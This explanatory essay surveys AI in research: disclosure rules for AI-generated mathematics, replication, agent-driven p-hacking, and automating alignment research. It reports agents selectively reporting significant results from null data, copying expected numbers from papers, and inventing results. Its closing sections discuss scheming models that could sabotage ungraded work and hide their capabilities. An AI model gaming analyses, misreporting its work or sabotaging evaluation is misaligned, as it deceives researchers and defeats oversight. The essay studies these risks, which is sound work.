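Authors can accept this demand more easily than they can meet it. When Levent Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he had not yet mastered large parts of it. He could take responsibility for the proof, but he could not have defended every step in a seminar. Checking the proof in Lean made up for this on correctness but not on citations, for which the working group also holds authors responsible.

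The declaration is voluntary and sets no penalties. The Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which endorsed it in July, called its recommendations "intentionally modest". One is that authors should include a section disclosing the tools they used. De Bie's count, three and a half months after publication, suggests that most authors in those two fields were not doing so. Nobody made the same count before June, so disclosure may have become somewhat more common.

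*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) gives an example of the secrecy that worried the declaration's drafters. In 2024 Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but it did not publish the methods in a refereed journal until more than a year later. Jim Portegies, who convened the working group, blamed commercial interest for such delays.

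### Recommendations to AI companies

On 29 September 2026, an advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton published a more specific set of demands, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics*. The group had asked mathematicians how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Its members would prefer companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use, and their recommendations are for companies that continue to do so.

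If a mathematician fully understands a result, the group wants that person to follow the usual customs, which means posting a preprint, submitting it to a journal and giving talks. For results that nobody understands yet, it asks the company to do the following:

- Search the literature and cite earlier papers that contain the same ideas, even if the model found the ideas independently.
- Have a model rewrite each proof in the style of an ordinary mathematics paper.
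- Put the papers in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls and that records later changes.
- Publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time it took and the estimated cost.
- Formalize the proofs as far as possible, and explain what remains unformalized.
- Explain how it chose the problems, and how many others of comparable difficulty the models failed to solve.

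The last request addresses Simon Willison's August complaint about undisclosed failures. The prompts matter because a prompt that contains the main idea of a proof changes who deserves credit for the proof, and outsiders can't tell whether it does unless they see the prompt.

The group also asks companies to pay for the work of understanding their results. Existing non-profit institutions would distribute the money, because the group doesn't want the companies or itself to choose who gets it. This would address part of what Fukui calls the understanding debt.

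OpenAI's October release, a week later, followed only some of this advice. The company disclosed roughly how many problems the model had attempted, but most of the papers came without Lean code. The advisory group cannot penalize companies that ignore its advice. Mathematicians have some influence because companies want their praise, but a company that solves a famous problem will get attention even if it doesn't publish its prompts.

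### Critics of the new rules

Some mathematicians think these rules concede too much. In *Where I Stand on AI*, Lazić (2026) refuses to use AI at all and objects particularly to papers described as "AI generated, human verified". Lazić describes authors who have one model write a proof in a field they don't know well, have another formalize it as insurance, and then add some references and their own names. Lazić compares them to a professor who polishes a student's solution, publishes it as the only author, and declares sole responsibility for its correctness.

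The comparison exposes a weakness in the Leiden approach, which asks for disclosure and human responsibility. The professor has provided both and still doesn't deserve to be called the author. However, removing the human name would leave nobody responsible for answering questions or correcting mistakes. Journals could name a person who answers for the paper without crediting that person with the proof.

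Lazić also predicts that mathematicians who put their names to AI-generated work will lose their reputations, and that those without permanent jobs will never get one. Anyone who believes this has another reason to hide their use of AI. But the profession seems unlikely to shun everyone who uses it, since in De Bie's figures a third of the papers in two fields already reported using it for the mathematics.

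In *Mathematicians need to act*, a percolation theorist writing as tasmin doesn't object to the declaration's statements but thinks they don't go far enough. The writer accepts that mathematicians may decide to use language models, but wants them to stop working with AI companies, which depend on mathematicians' knowledge and checking. The essay openly defends mathematicians' livelihoods. It also argues that outsiders should care, since fewer people will understand mathematics if talented young people leave because they think they have nothing to add.

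Other critics think the rules defend existing arrangements at the expense of research. Avasthi (2026) complains that the arXiv limits how much science it accepts to what its volunteers have time to handle. Submissions to its artificial-intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, much faster than the total, but the monthly limit on submissions is the same for everyone. Rejected papers count towards the limit, so a moderator's mistake can use up half of an author's monthly allowance. A laboratory that finishes three papers at once has to wait to submit them all, while a paper mill, a business that produces papers for sale, can avoid the limit by rotating its submitters.

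Avasthi would rather have machines do more of the checking and give faster treatment to authors who attach their data, code and a record of what AI tools did. Honest researchers already have these materials, which Avasthi expects to be hard to fake on a large scale. In mathematics the nearest equivalent is a Lean file, which a moderator could compile without reading the paper. But a machine that assessed ordinary papers could miss errors or reject good work, so authors would still need a person to appeal to.

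Fukui has a personal reason to distrust rules about how a paper was written. Journals rejected some of his other papers in 2026 without review, sometimes because editors suspected that AI had written the text. He grants that some of their criticisms were fair, but points out that none of them came from checking the mathematics. The reviewers' pledge and ICML's penalties aren't checks of the mathematics either. A correct theorem stays correct even if a model wrote the prose or its author broke a rule while reviewing someone else's paper.

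This objection is strongest where a kernel can check the result. Elsewhere, journals depend on the time and goodwill of a few experts, so rules that save their time also protect the accuracy of what gets published. In the example of the 100 papers, more errors got through partly because the referees were tired. But such a rule is worth having only if it saves more good work, by freeing referees to check it properly, than it turns away.

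Amit Harlev, a doctoral student at Cornell, wants to change what mathematicians are rewarded for. In *Dear conferences, journals, and hiring committees*, Harlev (2026) describes using AI to solve a significant open problem in queueing theory, then spending three weeks with an adviser finding the argument that made the proof clear, while worrying that somebody else would publish first. An author who cared only about being first would have posted the model's proof at once, and if some people do this, others have to follow or lose the credit. Harlev wants hiring committees to announce, in time for this year's applications, which kinds of work they will value now that AI can prove theorems.

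## How can automated research be checked in fields without proofs?

A moderator can compile a Lean file without reading the paper, but no program can determine whether a psychology experiment would give the same result a second time. Fields that depend on data rely on two main checks instead. Researchers repeat one another's studies, and they commit to an analysis before they can see which one gives the answer they want. AI makes it very easy to run a new analysis, which helps both people who check published findings and people who are searching for a publishable one.

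### What replication projects have found

In the early 2010s the psychologist Brian Nosek and his colleagues repeated 100 published psychology studies and matched the original result only 39 per cent of the time (The New York Times, 2026). Their 2015 report alarmed the field. Nosek later worked with cancer biologists to repeat 50 experiments on animals and human cells, and they reproduced fewer than half of the results.

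The largest recent project, SCORE, began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and grew to 865 researchers. A DARPA official wondered whether AI could predict which studies to trust, but testing this required first finding out which studies replicate. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) gives the results for 164 papers from 2009 to 2018, in subjects from economics to education. The team counted a replication as a success if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. By that standard, 49.3 per cent of the papers replicated. In about 40 per cent the effect was not significant, and in 9.7 per cent it was significant but in the opposite direction.

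The typical replication had a better than 99 per cent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original, so small samples don't explain these failures. The replications found smaller effects, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other, so the typical share fell from about 6 per cent to 1 per cent. Some shrinkage was inevitable because the team chose only positive findings, and a finding that owed part of its size to luck will usually look weaker the second time.

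The figure of one half depends on the definition of success. The team tried thirteen definitions and got rates from 28.6 to 74.8 per cent. The highest came from pooling the new and original data, which counts the original study as evidence for its own result. Researchers can also dispute whether a replication tested the same claim. If a 2009 experiment on political behaviour showed Americans a picture of President Obama, a team repeating it today must choose between Obama and the current president. Heawood did not have this difficulty with Kempe's proof, because a single map was enough to show that it was flawed.

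Replication is also slow. SCORE's researchers identified claims in 3,900 papers and completed replications for about 4 per cent of them, so most published findings are never checked this way.

### Deciding before the results are known

Researchers who preregister a study record their plan before they see the data. For a registered report, the journal also sends the plan to referees and decides whether to publish before anyone knows how the study will turn out, so authors don't need a significant result to get published.

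*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers. The results were positive in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

A 96 per cent share of positive results is hard to reach honestly. If every hypothesis psychologists tested were true and every study had an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect, only 80 per cent of the results would be positive. If 60 per cent of the hypotheses were true and the false ones passed 5 per cent of the time, the share would be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 50 per cent.

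The format may not explain the whole difference, because authors choose when to submit a registered report and may do so more often for claims they doubt. Scheel considers it plausible that less selective publication and fewer false positives explain part of the difference.

Preregistration works only if researchers can't try out the analysis before they register it. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* points out that they can when a language model produces the data, for example by sorting thousands of texts into categories. A researcher can reword the prompt until the result is significant, register that version, and then run it again. The paper proposes registering the analysis for a model that has not been released yet. This should expose a prompt that succeeded by luck, but not one that relies on a bias the next model shares.

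Any public dataset has the same weakness. An economist could always analyse old data privately before registering a plan, but this took weeks, and an agent can now do it in an afternoon.

### Can AI systems do the checking?

The most promising use of AI is redoing published analyses, which means rerunning the original code on the original data and checking whether the results match the numbers in the paper.

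Early results with a general chatbot were discouraging. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 288 researchers in 103 teams. Teams without AI reproduced 94 per cent of the results they were given, teams assisted by ChatGPT reproduced 91 per cent, and teams that left ChatGPT to work with minimal oversight reproduced 37 per cent. The teams without AI also found significantly more major coding errors than the assisted teams. The trial therefore found no benefit from adding the chatbot to a team of experts, though reproducing 37 per cent of results may be better than nothing for papers that no expert will ever check.

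Agents built for programming can do much better. Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, gave two of them the data and code for 54 papers. Claude Code got every tested result right in 78 per cent of the papers, and OpenAI's Codex in 36 per cent. Codex often stopped when a software package was missing or a file path pointed to the original author's computer, while Claude Code fixed these problems every time. These rates aren't comparable with the chatbot's 37 per cent, because the papers were different and, with a few deliberate exceptions, Alizadeh and colleagues had kept only results that came out the same in three manual runs.

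The exceptions were ten tasks with missing data or code, where the right answer was to report that the result could not be reproduced. Both agents, Claude Code and Codex, did so every time when they had only the files. When they also had the published paper, Claude Code was right 63 per cent of the time and Codex 90 per cent, because they sometimes copied the expected number from the paper. The researchers then added an instruction to look for defensible analyses that came closest to the published ones, and Claude Code scored 70 per cent and Codex 60 per cent. Seeing the paper was enough to mislead Claude Code, whereas most of the drop in Codex's score came after the instruction was added. Ten tasks are too few for a firm comparison, but hiding the published results from the agent is an obvious precaution.

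In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents write the analyses for 48 papers. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the reported numbers or the original code. Their estimates had the same sign as the original in 78 to 91 per cent of cases, depending on the system, whereas guessing "positive" every time would have been right in 68 per cent. With the best system, over 80 per cent of the estimates fell within the original's 95 per cent confidence interval. These figures exclude estimates that the agents failed to produce, about 18 per cent on average.

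Problems in the paper itself were the most common source of disagreement. One paper left out how its data coded political parties, and Claude Code guessed that 100 meant Democrats when the correct code was 200. A human reader would have had to guess too. A journal could run this kind of test on every submission and ask authors to supply the missing details, which few referees have time to look for.

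But a false finding can pass all these tests. If an effect appeared in the original sample by luck, it will appear again whenever anyone analyses the same sample correctly. Exposing it takes data that the original study didn't use. SCORE's researchers used existing data of this kind for 61 of the 157 papers whose effect sizes they could compare. An agent might find and analyse such data by itself, and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that works on research credibility, has helped to build a benchmark of agents' ability to carry out replications. The other 96 papers needed newly collected data, and computing can't replace the volunteers in a psychology experiment.

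### When another analysis costs almost nothing

The 64 per cent chance of a false positive in twenty independent tests rises to over 99 per cent in a hundred. Statisticians have a simple correction, which is to divide the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For twenty tests the threshold becomes 0.25 per cent, and the chance of any false positive is

1 − 0.9975²⁰ ≈ 4.9 per cent.

A reader can apply this correction only if the author discloses all twenty tests, but an agent may have run hundreds of tests and reported only one.

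*Inference after coding agents* measures how serious the problem can become. The researchers simulated trials of an employment programme that had no effect on anything, and asked agents for one "compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 per cent of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 88 per cent and GPT-6 Luna 98 per cent. An analysis chosen in advance would have given a significant result about 5 per cent of the time. The request for something compelling partly explains these rates, although the researchers also told the agents to discuss how exploratory the finding was. Some agents tried to correct for multiple tests, but the correction didn't work because they had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

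Agents can reach biased conclusions even if nobody asks for a striking result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, the researchers gave agents survey data and asked whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. Each agent was given a short paragraph stating a belief for or against immigration and was told to analyse the data rigorously. Each tried 100 statistical models and reported one. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between their average estimates was 72 per cent as large as the gap between human teams with opposite views. Some of the gap between the agents remained when the researchers shuffled the data so that there was no relationship to find.

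The researchers repeated the experiment on three other questions, and an AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 reported analyses. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40 and passed 31 by majority vote. Most of the analyses were therefore defensible by themselves, and a referee would have trouble objecting to them. Agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results at first, but their results diverged as they chose which models to try next, and they then tended to report a result that suited their belief. A complete run of 100 models cost about $1.68.

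The same low price makes it possible to detect selective reporting. The researchers collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed review, at a cost of about $100, and measured how unusual a reported result was among them. Their m-value is

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at or below the reported one) and (share at or above it).

If 1.5 per cent of the analyses give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong for a given analysis. If the human teams had picked at random from the agents' collection, about 5 per cent of their results would have had an m-value below 0.05. In fact, 13.5 per cent of their results did, as did 40 per cent of their statistically significant results.

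A low m-value is a good reason to ask authors why they chose an analysis, but not to reject it, because the best analysis of a difficult question may be one that few people or agents think of. The agents that supply the comparison may also tend to make the same mistake, which would make a careful human analysis look extreme. Rebuilding the collection with another company's model gave similar m-values, which reduces this worry but does not remove it.

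In *Inference after coding agents*, the researchers propose rerunning the agent that did the work. They give it random subsets of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. An agent that chose on principle should do so about equally often whether or not the result looks good. If p is the reported p-value, a is the rate of choosing the analysis again when its result is at least as significant as the original, and b is the rate otherwise, the corrected p-value is

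p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

When a and b are equal, the corrected value is p. If p is 0.02, a is 20 per cent and b is 2 per cent, the corrected value is 0.004 / (0.004 + 0.0196), or about 0.17, and the finding is no longer significant.

In the simulated trials, the method reduced GPT-6 Luna's rate of false findings from 98 per cent to 5.1 per cent, using 640 reruns for each analysis. But when the researchers built a modest effect into the data, the corrected test detected it only 49.5 per cent of the time, compared with 78.8 per cent for a test fixed in advance. The method can rerun only the agent, so if a person reads the first result and rewrites the instructions, that choice can't be replayed.

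Agents don't always search for flattering results. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers had agents write two machine-learning papers. Seven of eleven respondents expected the agents to p-hack or select results, but the researchers read the raw records and all the code and found no sign of it. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. Assistant agents invented or misreported results five times, but the lead agent, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. Two papers are too few to establish how often agents behave this well. The study does show an advantage of automation, because the agents left a complete record of their discarded ideas for others to read, which human scientists seldom do.

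### The CRISPR-like enzyme

An agent that analyzes biological data also can't observe the biology behind the data, whereas a programming agent can run its program to see whether it fails. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) warns that data-analysis agents could produce publishable claims faster than scientists can test them, and it calls for new reporting standards that push authors harder to try to refute their own findings.

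In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists turned into a gene-editing tool. Other biologists can check that the sequences are in the databases, and laboratory experiments can eventually show what the enzymes do, which was still unknown in early October. Neither check would show who had the idea first or how much people helped the agents.

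Both questions soon became controversial. CNN reported in October that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The New York Times had reported in September that Anthropic said it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

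To test these explanations, an outsider would need the full instructions and logs of the search, as well as the company's records of its training data and of who could open users' conversations. Repeating the search wouldn't help much, since the enzymes would be in the databases no matter who noticed them first, and a newer model might find them because its training data included news of the discovery.

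### Can AI systems do alignment research?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend. Automating it raises a special difficulty, because the researcher may be the same kind of system it is studying, and a mistake may go unnoticed until a dangerous system is in use.

Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that companies should nevertheless try. If AI systems speed up the development of more powerful successors while safety work still depends on a few people, the safety work will fall behind. His goal is a system that can safely do everything the best human alignment researchers do. Such a system should be easier to build than an aligned superintelligence, and could then help to build one.

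Carlsmith thinks the main obstacle, apart from deliberate sabotage, is telling good research from bad. He distinguishes three kinds of research by how people evaluate it. The table adds an example of each from alignment.

| Kind of research | How people evaluate it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | They see whether a score improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on a set of tests |
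| Normal science | They compare it with experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out what leads a model to pretend to share its trainers' goals |
| Conceptual research | They think about it and argue | Deciding what tests on today's models imply about a far more capable one |

Automated researchers have already done well where there is a score. For Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, the problem was how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. It stands in for the problem people will face if they have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered,

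(S − W) / (C − W),

where W is the weak model's performance, C is what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers, and S is what it achieves when it learns from the weak model. If W is 60 and C is 80, a score of 0.23 means that the strong model reaches 64.6, and a score of 0.97 means that it reaches 79.4.

Anthropic reports that two human researchers scored 0.23 in seven days, and that Claude agents scored 0.97 after another five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, and two people have only 336 hours between them in a week, so the effort wasn't equal. But at $22 an hour, a company can easily buy more of the agents' time.

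Wen and colleagues reasonably conclude that automating this kind of research is already practical, but their score depends on having the correct answers. People supervising a system that knows more than they do wouldn't have those answers, so they couldn't calculate C or tell how much of the gap a method had closed. The agents' success also didn't carry over well. According to *Claude AARs Beat Humans on Alignment, Fail in Production*, a summary of the experiment, the method improved a production version of Claude Sonnet by only half a point, which was not statistically significant.

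In August 2026 Anthropic published a second experiment, in which Claude trained models to do better on public benchmarks of alignment failures. Such a benchmark can show that a model deceives people less often in the situations the benchmark's designers thought of, but experts still have to judge whether the model has become more honest in general. Anthropic calls measuring success in alignment research "enormously challenging".

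Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the strongest case for pessimism in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They argue that even if research agents are not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal, the agents could produce a convincing but badly mistaken assessment that the next model is safe. Testing such an assessment directly would mean putting a possibly dangerous system where it could do serious harm, so people have to infer whether the model is safe from indirect evidence.

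Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in this evidence to be harder to spot than human errors. Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that survive tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers don't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested.

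Several well-conducted studies can also lead to a wrong conclusion if they share a flawed assumption. Suppose that three tests each have a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is one in a thousand. But if all three rely on an assumption that has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong, and none of them can detect the danger when it is wrong, that chance rises to about 5 per cent. This is fifty times higher, even though each test was carried out correctly. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share assumptions.

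Other sciences have recovered from shared errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a medium called the aether, and physicists gave up the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiment and Einstein's theory of relativity. That error did little harm in the decades it lasted, but a company that wrongly believes its next model is safe may discover the mistake only after releasing it. A reader replying to *Can we safely automate alignment research?* on the forum LessWrong adds that work on making AI more capable eventually meets an objective test, such as revenue, while people can judge alignment only by fallible opinion. If so, alignment research may be inherently harder to automate.

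Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks companies could first automate the research that experiments can check, and then use the automated researchers to develop better ways of evaluating the rest. He points out that people often judge work partly by how it was produced. A reader who can't follow a textbook on string theory can still ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. Similarly, researchers could train an AI system on easy problems, test it on harder ones that they can still mark, and use the results to predict how it will do on problems that they can't mark.

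This prediction fails if the system is scheming, because such a system could do honest work on the problems it expects people to grade and sabotage the others. It could also hide how capable it is. Carlsmith compares the difficulty to judging an alibi. A detailed, consistent story is good evidence when it comes from an ordinary suspect, who would struggle to invent one, but worthless when it comes from a superintelligence. His plan therefore needs an independent way to detect or prevent scheming, such as tools for reading a model's goals from its internal workings.

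Even with an honest system, somebody has to judge whether the marked problems are enough like the unmarked ones. That judgment is conceptual research, the kind Carlsmith considers hardest to evaluate, and the weak result on Claude Sonnet shows how a method can fail when conditions change. Leaving the work to human researchers wouldn't avoid the problem, because they also share assumptions and already disagree about which alignment research is good. Carlsmith doubts that untrained people could assess new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them, and experts might be just as unable to assess superhuman alignment research. But he wants the first automated researchers only to match the best human experts, which helps because other experts can at least try to judge work at that level.
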